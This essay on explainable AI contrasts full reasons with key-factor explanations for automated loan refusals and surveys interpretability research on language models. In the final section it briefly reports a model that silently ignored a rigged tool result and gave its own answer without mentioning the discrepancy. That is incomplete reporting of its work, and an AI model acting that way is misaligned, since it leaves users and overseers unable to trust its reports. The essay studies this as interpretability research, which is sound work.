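# Full reasons and key factors: what explanations can be asked of black-box models

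## Two questions about an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how people can understand what a computer model does and why it produces its outputs. Most of these models come from machine learning, where a computer fits a model to data about past cases and nobody writes the rules by hand. Lenders use such models to judge who will repay, employers use them to sort job applications, and some courts in the United States use them in decisions about bail and parole. The people affected usually learn little more than the outcome.

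Suppose a bank relies on a model to decide on a woman's loan application and turns her down. She can ask, "Why did you refuse me?" A proper answer would explain how and why the model got from her details to a refusal, completely enough for her to predict what it would do in similar cases, including her own next year. This is called a full reason. She can also ask, "What counted against me?" A short list would answer that, such as a missed payment and a lack of savings. A list of the items that contributed most to an outcome, or whose change would have altered it, is called a key-factor explanation. People don't usually separate the two questions in conversation, so someone who asks why and hears "because of the missed payment" will normally accept that as the reason.

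Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes nearly the same distinction. An explanation of a model's functionality describes the general logic by which it turns inputs into outputs, whereas an explanation of its behaviour identifies what influenced a particular output. The second requires less, because one can identify an influence without knowing every relationship and weight inside the model. This distinction doesn't match the applicant's two questions exactly, since a full reason also concerns a single refusal. But nobody can give her a full reason without revealing a good part of the general logic.

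When she asks "why", she may instead want to know whether the bank was right, or within its rights, to refuse her. She is then asking for a justification, which can be sound even when it has nothing to do with how the refusal came about. A loan officer could defend the refusal by citing a missed payment that the model never used. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a draft specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, from a "justification", which gives sufficient grounds for choosing the decision without assuming that those grounds played any part in it.

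### From application form to refusal

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a model broadly, as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something such as a system, a process or data. A lender's model is, more specifically, a function that takes in details about a person and returns a number or a category. Each input the model uses, such as income or a missed payment, is called a feature. Features need not match the boxes on the application form, because the bank may process the raw answers first. For example, it might compute "steady income" from a year of account statements. Anything about the woman that the features leave out cannot affect the result.

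The model outputs a prediction, and the bank uses it to make a decision. A prediction can be about the past, such as a diagnosis of last week's power failure, but in lending it is usually about the future. It takes the form of a score, often the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard set-up, in which a function *f* assigns the person *x*₀ a score *f*(*x*₀). The bank grants her the loan if the score is at least a threshold *t* and refuses it otherwise.

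So a refusal depends on both the model's score and a threshold that doesn't come from the model. A woman who scores 0.58 is refused a loan if the threshold is 0.6 but gets it if the threshold is 0.5. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise separates an output such as "you will not default on a loan" from the action that follows it, and treats a system as fully automated when both happen without human involvement. But usage varies, and the 2025 ISO/IEC draft applies "decision" to whatever the system produces to fulfil its task, which may be a class, a sentence or an image.

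A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this happens when the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or when it is proprietary and outsiders never see it. The ISO/IEC draft has a separate entry for each sense, "closed box" where one can obtain only the outputs and "opaque box" where the workings are not intelligible in themselves. A bank can end secrecy by publishing its model, but this does little to explain a large neural network, with its many layers of small calculations. Anyone could then read its millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and still learn almost nothing about how it works. The applicant may well face both obstacles, while the bank's own staff may have full access to the model but be unable to follow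 it.

A bank that wants to be able to explain its refusals can use an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes these as glass-box models, whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for people to follow directly. Or the bank can keep its opaque model and apply a separate method to it, for instance by feeding it slightly altered applications and recording how the output changes. This produces a post-hoc explanation but leaves the model as complicated as before. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design, and post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

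Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour, and a local explanation concerns one output. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer who asks about a credit decision needs a local one. According to Mittelstadt, a local explanation can cite just one aspect of the model that led to the output, such as a single feature value with a critical influence. Both of the refused applicant's questions are local because they concern only her refusal, but a full reason must also let her foresee the outcomes of other cases.

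### A lending rule small enough to check

Suppose the bank's model has just three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a missed payment on record, whether she has a steady income, and whether she has savings. These make eight possible applicants. The bank approves an application if there is no missed payment and the applicant has a steady income, savings, or both.

| Case | Missed payment | Steady income | Savings | Outcome |
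|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | approved |
| 2 | no | yes | no | approved |
| 3 | no | no | yes | approved |
| 4 | no | no | no | refused |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | refused |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | refused |
| 8 (the applicant) | yes | no | no | refused |

The refused woman is case 8. She has a missed payment, no steady income and no savings, so all three features count against her. The rule fits the scheme of scores and thresholds if approval is scored 1 and refusal 0. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 then gives the outcomes in the table.

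The reader can see the rule, and so can check by hand what any method of explanation gets right or wrong about it. The applicant sees only the refusal, so the model is a black box to her, but only because the rule is secret. Anyone who saw the rule would understand it in a few seconds, so if an explanation leaves something out, it can't be because the model is complex.

### From the rule to the factors, but not back

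If the applicant knows the bank's rule, she can answer both of her questions. The bank lends only to people who have no missed payments and who have a steady income or savings. She fails both conditions, and either failure would have been enough for a refusal. This is a full reason, and it contains the factors. The missed payment counted against her by itself, and the lack of a steady income and the lack of savings counted against her together.

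It also shows her what would happen if her circumstances changed. Günther and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who might want to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. For this applicant, it would not. A steady income alone would move her from case 8 to case 6, savings alone to case 7, and a clean payment record alone to case 4, and the bank refuses all three. To get the loan, she needs a clean record plus one of the other two, which is case 2 or case 3.

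If the bank gives the applicant a list instead of the rule, it might write that three things counted against her: a missed payment, no steady income and no savings. All of this is true, but she can't work out the rule from it.

There are 256 ways to fill in the last column of the table, since each of the eight cases can go either way. Even if she assumes that a better record, an income or savings never hurts anyone's chances, and that each of the three features makes a difference to at least one possible applicant, nine rules remain. The bank would refuse her under all of them. Under one, the bank approves anybody with at least one point in their favour, so a savings account would have been enough. Another requires any two points. A third requires all three, so she would have to put everything right before applying again. The bank's actual rule is among the nine, but she can't tell from the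 letter which one it is.

A more detailed letter helps, up to a point. If the bank adds that the missed payment weighed most and that the other two factors weighed less, and equally, this eliminates seven of the nine rules. Of the two that remain, the real one requires no missed payment *and* either an income or savings. The other approves anyone who has no missed payment *or* who has both an income and savings. The two rules differ on whether a clean payment record alone would get her the loan, which she is likely to care about. It would under the second rule, but under the real one she would be refused again.

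The gap widens very fast with more features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible applicants and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits, and most real features have more than two possible values. Assuming that the bank is sensible still rules out a great many of these rules, but an applicant who has only the letter can't check that assumption. The list is still useful, because an applicant who has never missed a payment can learn from it that the bank's records are wrong.

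### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

People use "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways, so the field has no settled term for either the full reason for a decision or the key factors behind it.

The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), which is attached to the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers why the model produced that output. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers how the model arrived at the output. The paper notes in a footnote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part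 of a framework now under revision, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and answers "how", while interpretability concerns what the output means in context and answers "why".

If a bank tells its supervisor that "our model is explainable but not interpretable", the meaning depends on whose definitions the reader uses. Under the FSI's definitions, the bank can give reasons for individual outputs but cannot show how the model works inside. Under NIST's, it can describe how the model works but not what the output means for the customer.

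Neither pairing matches the applicant's two questions, either. In the FSI scheme, "why" is the less demanding question, because every inherently interpretable model is explainable but not every explainable model is inherently interpretable, and post-hoc lists of influential features count towards explainability. A supervisor using that scheme could ask why and accept key factors as an answer. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, merges the two questions. It uses an ISO standard's definition of explainability as the ability to express the "important factors" behind a result, and adds that this is intended to answer the question "why". In the specification it published in September 2025, ISO/IEC refers instead to enabling people to comprehend the *reasons* for a system's behaviour. It acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella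 term.

Researchers are no more consistent. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models that are simple by design. *Interpretability*, a chapter in a standard textbook, treats the two terms as interchangeable. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia also considered them interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found the same disagreement in the literature as late as October 2026.

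Research on explainability is often loose about goals as well as labels. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers' own reading on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, but an error of that size would not account for the difference between them. A bank can choose from many methods for producing explanations, but for most of them it will have to work out for itself which of the applicant's questions, if either, the output answers.

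## What a full reason would contain, and why an opaque model may not supply one

When the refused applicant asks why, the bank could give her four different answers, and all four could be true. It could show her the steps of the computation, the rule those steps carry out, how the model acquired that rule, or the grounds for thinking the refusal was right.

Suppose the bank's program checks for a missed payment first. In case 8 it finds one, refuses the loan and stops, so the complete trace of her case doesn't include her income or savings. Another programmer might have written the same rule so that the program looks for an income or savings first. It finds neither, refuses the loan and stops, and this trace doesn't include the missed payment. The two programs treat all eight possible applicants identically, but their traces of her refusal have no checks in common. Either trace would probably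 leave her thinking that she had only one thing to put right.

The rule doesn't mislead her in this way, because it also covers applications that nobody has made yet. There is often more than one way to write a rule. The bank could write this one as a scorecard, with two points for a clean payment record, one for a steady income and one for savings, and lend to anyone with at least three points. The scorecard gives the same outcomes as the table in all eight cases, and some people will find it easier to follow.

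She might understand the rule and still wonder why a missed payment matters so much. If machine learning produced the rule, the answer comes from the records of past borrowers and the procedure that fitted the model to them. Sometimes this answer is exact. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that looks for short lists of if-then rules. It adds the fraction of past cases that a list gets wrong to a fixed penalty for each rule, and returns the list with the lowest total. If the penalty is 0.01, the list includes an extra rule because that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

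Engineers can describe the fitting procedure of a large neural network just as precisely, but they usually can't say which past cases produced a particular habit of the model. Some designs make this link explicit, such as the one in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), whose predictions depend openly on particular training cases. People can then compare the new case with the old ones, as doctors and lawyers often do. Knowing where a rule came from can also show that it is a bad one. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of equipment and has no medical content. Someone who knows how the hospitals collected the images can work out why the word was useful in training and why it might be useless in another hospital.

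### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the right to an explanation is of little use to a bank's customers unless it includes a justification. Górski starts from the distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a result, and the context of justification, in which they defend it to others. In a court, intuition and personal bias may help produce a ruling, but the written judgment cites the law. Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the case, and Górski thinks technical explanations often give people something similar.

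According to Górski, a proper justification states the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connects them in an argument that both the customer and a supervisor can follow. A list of weights doesn't do this. Most explanation methods serve developers who want to improve their models, and a customer can easily misread the results. For example, she may learn that income carries half the weight in the model overall, even though her credit history decided her case. European consumer credit law entitles borrowers to an explanation of the "logic" of an automated assessment, but Górski finds that this could mean anything from a bare notice that the bank used AI to the complete set of formulas.

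A justification unconnected to how the bank decided doesn't protect her. If the real model had marked her down for her postcode, a well-argued letter about her missed payment would keep her from finding out she had grounds to object. Górski would keep technical explanations and reads the right to an explanation as covering both kinds. But Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, supported by a layer of expert rules. Such a system could write a persuasive letter for any refusal, including a wrongful one, so a justification can't replace a full reason.

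A justification doesn't always need one either. If the bank's records show that 30 in 100 past borrowers with her score failed to repay, and its policy is to stop lending at 20 in 100, it has grounds for refusing her even if nobody there understands the model. But these are grounds for relying on the score, and she may still want to know why it was so low.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask "why" seldom want everything the question could cover. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many why-questions implicitly ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that a good answer cites something in the history of the first case that has no counterpart in the second. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this idea into explainable AI research with a 2019 survey of social science findings on explanation.

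Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me rather than my sister?" Her sister has a clean payment record and a steady income but no savings (case 2). The answer can leave out savings, because neither of them has any, and mention only the missed payment and the lack of an income. If she compares herself with a brother who has a clean record and savings but no income (case 3), the answer can leave out income and mention the missed payment and the lack of savings. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, the model can't be used to explain that, because it only outputs approval or refusal. She would have to ask about the range of loans the bank offers.

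People often compare an outcome with the one they expected. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, draw on Miller's work to argue that explanations matter most when an outcome conflicts with what someone already believed. They also think the European Union's Court of Justice had a contrastive question in mind in a 2025 ruling, namely why a consumer received the score she did "instead of another one".

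A contrastive answer is much shorter than a full reason and gives the applicant less information. She learns from the comparison with her sister that a clean record and an income would together be enough, but not whether either would have been enough alone. If most people who ask why want a key-factor explanation like this one, an opaque model may still be able to satisfy them, even if the following argument is sound.

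### The argument from size

The case for saying that nobody can give a full reason for an opaque model's output has four steps:

1. A complete trace of the computation exists, but it is too large for anyone to grasp.
2. No rule that is short enough for people to follow need match the model on every input.
3. So any account that people can follow leaves something out.
4. Nobody can demand the impossible, so nobody can demand a full reason.

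Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, argued in 2016 that algorithms can be opaque because their owners keep them secret, because most people lack the training to read them, or because machine learning at a useful scale works in ways that don't fit human reasoning. Only the third could make a full reason impossible, so this problem doesn't affect every model that people call a black box.

COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use widely in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because it is secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The company could therefore explain a defendant's score, whether or not trade-secret law lets it refuse to. Lack of training can also be overcome. Most borrowers can't read the formula of a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the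 results and converts the sum into a probability, but a bank employee who can read it could explain it to them. So a bank that says it can't explain why it refused a loan because its model is a black box should also say which kind of black box it means.

### A long trace and a short rule

Even fairly small modern models have very long traces. *TabAbax* (2026) presents a neural network for tables of data, such as a bank's loan records. The version that sorts cases into classes has 28.85 million parameters and uses all of them for every prediction. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take eleven months.

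Engineers can retrace a large language model's whole computation if they record the arithmetic and the random draws that select each word, but the record is hard to understand. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise's Data Blog, confuses tracing with understanding when it says that the models' outputs "defy step by step tracing" because they are probabilistic.

But a computation with a long trace can still follow a short rule. A pocket calculator performs thousands of switching operations to multiply two ten-digit numbers, yet "it multiplied them" fully describes how the answer depends on the input. The argument therefore holds only if large models lack such short descriptions. Research on the internals of language models is partly an attempt to find such descriptions.

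Most possible rules have no short description. A page of text holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits if each character takes eight, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different pages. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible applicants and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, each of which fits on a page, if only as a table of outcomes. With twenty features there are just over a million possible applicants and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. Forty pages of text could describe only a vanishingly small fraction of these.

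This supports the second step, which is only that no short rule need exist. It doesn't show that a given bank's model lacks one. Training picks up regularities in past cases rather than choosing at random from all conceivable rules, and the regularities in lending may be fairly simple. Somebody has to examine the model to find out whether it follows a short rule, and a bank that only cites the number of parameters hasn't done that.

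A simple model that is as accurate as an opaque one doesn't necessarily explain it, because the two can disagree about individuals. Two lending models that are each right about 90 of the same 100 applicants can give different answers for as many as 20 of them. Rudin compares COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which shows that courts might do without COMPAS, but it doesn't explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

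### What a short account leaves out

Rudin puts the third step more strongly, saying that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about what produced them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS scores, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are themselves correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may make no use of race beyond these correlations. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries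 of predictions" rather than explanations.

One can measure how much a short account omits. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, took explanations from four widely used methods and turned each into a set of curves, one for each feature, showing how the output varies with that feature. They added the curves together and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's output for new cases. Across 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model, the best method captured about 80% of the variation in the outputs and the worst 54%. Separate curves can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The bank's small rule has such an interaction, since a steady income gets an applicant a loan only if she has no missed payment.

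All this concerns accounts of the whole model, but the applicant wants a full reason for one refusal. As Rudin notes of some logical models, a model can be too large to follow and still allow a short, exact reason for each output. Take a decision tree in which every applicant answers 14 yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. It can have 16,384 endpoints, too many for anyone to keep in mind. But an applicant can read her own 14 questions and answers, and everyone who gives the same answers gets the same outcome. She doesn't learn the outcomes on other branches, but the bank can show her the branches nearest to hers. So the third step doesn't follow from size alone. It also depends on how the model is built, and a neural network has no such paths to read.

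Not every omission matters. Debevoise Data Blog compares the question to asking how someone fell ill. "I was run down and caught a virus at a party" is a good answer, although it leaves out almost everything that happened among the person's cells. A full reason only has to let the applicant predict similar cases, and an account can do that while leaving out a good deal. Such a reason becomes harder to give as we count more cases as similar and accept fewer mistakes. For a large neural network with strong interactions, giving one may well be impossible in practice, but the bank would have to show this for its own model.

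### The bank chose the model

The last step relies on the principle philosophers call "ought implies can". If the bank can't explain its model's refusals in full, insisting that it do so seems pointless. But the bank caused this inability itself. An auditor doesn't excuse a company for failing to show receipts it has shredded, because the company could have kept them.

Rudin's work suggests that lawmakers can require banks, courts and hospitals to use a different model rather than explain an inexplicable one. Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would let organisations use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Organisations would then have to try those methods, and others could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth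 the loss of interpretability.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the stronger rule more strictly. The organisation must *prove* that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and black boxes would then probably make high-stakes decisions rarely if ever. CORELS can prove that no other rule list does better by its own measure on a given set of past cases, and it did so for the Florida data in under a minute. But there are many other kinds of interpretable model, and people keep inventing new ones, so nobody can search them all. In practice a regulator would have to accept something less, such as a record of serious attempts to find an interpretable model.

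Rudin admits that the stronger rule has drawbacks. Interpretable models take more skill and computing effort to build. Companies that now charge for each prediction would lose income, and some might stop developing useful systems if the rule applied too broadly. The most common objection, though, is that interpretable models are less accurate.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data are a table of meaningful features, as in lending, Rudin finds that simple models such as logistic regression often perform about as well as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Rudin wrote this in 2018, and the opaque models have improved since.

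*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date, ranks methods on 51 real tasks chosen from 1,053 available datasets. *TabAbax* reproduces its results as of October 2026, and the table below shows four of the methods on the 38 tasks that sort cases into classes. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, depends on how often one method beats another. The last column gives each method's average gap from the best method on each dataset.

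| Method | Type | Elo rating | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | opaque, pretrained neural network | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| XGBoost | opaque, many decision trees added together | 1,340 | 20.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | interpretable, a sum of curves | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | interpretable, a weighted sum | 1,027 | 33.1% |

An EBM learns a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up the values. It is close behind XGBoost, which has long been a standard choice for this kind of data. By the usual Elo formula, XGBoost would do better on about 60% of datasets. So Rudin's claim still holds up fairly well against the sort of model Rudin had in mind, but not against the newest ones. LimiX-2 is one of several networks that are pretrained on other tables and use the examples in a new table to make predictions for it. By the same formula, it would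 beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

Ratings of this kind measure how reliably one method wins, but not how much applicants would notice the difference. A more concrete measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In the experiments by Selbæk and Hammer, four types of opaque model averaged 0.917, a sum of curves reached 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. Out of every 1,000 pairs, the sum of curves would therefore put 17 fewer in the right order than the opaque models. LimiX-2 and its rivals weren't among the opaque models tested, so the gap to the current best is probably larger.

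In credit scoring, how much predictive performance a lender loses by using an interpretable model depends heavily on which one it chooses. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports scores of 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.719 for logistic regression in predicting credit defaults in Taiwan. The difference was only 0.019 on survey data from four East African countries, but those models predicted who had a bank account, not who would default. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used more flexible interpretable models, including an explainable boosting machine (EBM), on loans from the Lending Club platform. With only 10 features, compared with about 87 in the full data, these models performed comparably to XGBoost.

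Other tasks show a wider spread. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by their macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but an ordinary decision tree scored 0.932. Across the datasets, the better of these two simple models trailed the best opaque model by between 0.015 and 0.19. A regulator who tried only one interpretable method could therefore greatly overestimate how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.001 of an ordinary neural network or beat it on every dataset, though XGBoost beat both on most of them.

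People can't always follow the models labelled "interpretable", though these comparisons assume they can. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the curves and surfaces that EBMs learn are often so irregular that practitioners can't make sense of them or check them against what they know about the subject. Koike restricts each pair of features to one simple shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard sums of single-feature curves and came close to models that use unrestricted pairs. A bank that wants a model its staff can follow may therefore have to give up a little more accuracy than it would with an EBM.

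Rudin objects to leaderboards in general because they hold the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The large gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, notice errors in the data and correct them. People also have more chances to make mistakes when they use complicated models. If clerks enter 130 items for a COMPAS score and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Benchmarks don't measure either effect, but we also have no measurement showing that these effects outweigh the newest models' lead.

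In lending, then, the fourth step of the argument fails. A regulator can get full reasons, or something close to them, by requiring models that allow them. This loses some accuracy, so lenders would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who wouldn't. Rudin's rule doesn't settle whether that trade is worthwhile, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Bauer and colleagues raise the harder question of whether to restrict opaque models even when they clearly predict better, and leave it open. For tasks such as reading free text, where no interpretable model performs nearly as well, a regulator could still forbid using opaque models for certain decisions.

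A compromise is to combine both kinds of model. Kanziga and colleagues start from a logistic regression, let an opaque model correct it, and then work out how much of each person's score came from the correction. The combination was as accurate as XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. But on the East African data, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to have over 30% of their score come from the correction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. If a bank used such a system, the people with the least education would most often get the decisions that are hardest to explain.

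### What people can say about their own decisions

Banks can also answer that their human staff never gave full reasons. According to a post on the Debevoise Data Blog, a loan officer who turns someone down probably doesn't know every factor in her decision, such as how much her view of the economy mattered or exactly why she was sceptical about the applicant's side business. A law firm's interviewers may each want to hire the same student for a different reason, and the firm can't say how much weight it gave to her grades, her Arabic or her body language. It can say what mainly impressed everyone, and people normally accept that. The post suggests that a CV-scoring tool that could name the two factors that weighed most would explain its scores about as well as a human reviewer does.

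The comparison shows that we let people make important decisions without a full reason, but it leaves out what we ask of them instead. Górski points to judges who rely on expert witnesses. Polish courts aren't bound by an expert's opinion. They rarely depart from it, but a judge can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. By the same standard, a bank that relies on a score must still give the customer an argument for the refusal, and can't just say that the score was too low.

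People can also respond to new information. If the applicant tells a loan officer that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the officer can reconsider. An officer who works from an opaque score has more trouble doing this, because she can't tell what the score already takes into account. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

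The excuse is also a better one for people than for models, and there are two reasons to expect more of a model. A bank can't hire a loan officer whose mind is open to inspection, but many people can offer it a model that is. A model's blind spots also affect everyone who applies, while an officer's affect only the customers she sees.

In one way, a bank can also learn more from a model than from a loan officer. It can run the same application through the model ten thousand times in a few minutes, changing a different detail each time, whereas nobody could expect a loan officer to judge each version afresh. The bank can then check whether the two factors it names in its letter made a difference.

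## Looking inside a language model, or asking it for its reasons

Suppose the bank replaces its three-feature rule with a large language model that reads an applicant's letter and account statements and writes either "approve" or "refuse". The bank no longer has a short rule to publish, and no interpretable model reads free text nearly as well. Researchers have proposed two other ways to get a full reason. The bank's engineers could look inside the model and work out what it computes, or they could ask the model why it refused the applicant. The model would write a fluent reply, but that reply might have little to do with how it reached its decision.

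A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its output one token at a time. At each token, every layer of the model calculates a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. These lists contain whatever the model has extracted from the text so far, but a person can't read that information directly from the numbers.

### Following one answer through the network

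In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability team's research site. The papers are about attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that led to one output. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To draw one, the researchers first train a substitute for part of each layer. The substitute does nearly the same job but has far more components, only a few of which are active at any moment, and this makes them easier to label. If a component becomes active mainly in passages about Texas, the researchers label it "Texas". They call these components "features", though the components are parts of the model, not inputs to it. Then, for a single prompt, they calculate how much each active component raises or lowers the others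 and the final output. They remove the weak links and group components with similar labels.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates components for Texas, which combine with components for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas components for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An account like this starts to resemble a full reason, because people can use it to predict what the model will do in cases they haven't tried.

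A graph can also show which of two causes had more influence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to investigate a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of its own software tools. They gave it a problem whose answer was 491 and had it run a program rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the graph, both numbers influenced the reply, but a component for "ends in 91", already active when the model read the question, outweighed the one for 92.

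The method often fails to give such a clear answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even a successful graph is incomplete. The substitute doesn't reproduce the layers exactly, so some of the influence comes from error terms that nobody can label. The graph also shows information moving from one word to another, but not why the model connected them. At that success rate, a bank with 1,000 loan refusals to explain could expect understandable graphs for about 250 of them, and probably fewer, because loan files are much longer than the prompts in these examples.

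### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in ordinary words. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which receives only the text, tries to rebuild the activation. A round of training has four steps:

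1. The researchers run the original model on a passage and record the activation *h* at one token.
2. The verbaliser writes a description of *h* in under 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor turns the description into a new list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. The error is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small one.

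A description should allow a good reconstruction only if it contains much of the information in the activation. The researchers compare the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an average error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%, of the variation. The autoencoders in the paper explained between 60% and 80%.

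This target doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two modules could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore start by training both modules on summaries of the passages written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variation, and the verbaliser can write coherent English before the main training begins.

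To test whether the descriptions are informative, the researchers set up five tasks where they knew in advance what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly, as on a classification task where the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers also paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

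The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements, and training doesn't make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about such details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Readers can catch this kind of mistake by looking at the passage, but they can't look up what the model was computing. One way to test a description of that computation is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice and the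 carrots to cheese, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". So the description had identified something the model was using, though a description of another activation might not.

The verbaliser is also a black box. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences that go beyond the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement. The verbaliser describes what is present at one point in the computation, but not how the model uses it. At the end of the refused woman's application, it might write "poor payment history, refusal likely". Even if that were true, she wouldn't know whether a clean record would have been enough to get her the loan.

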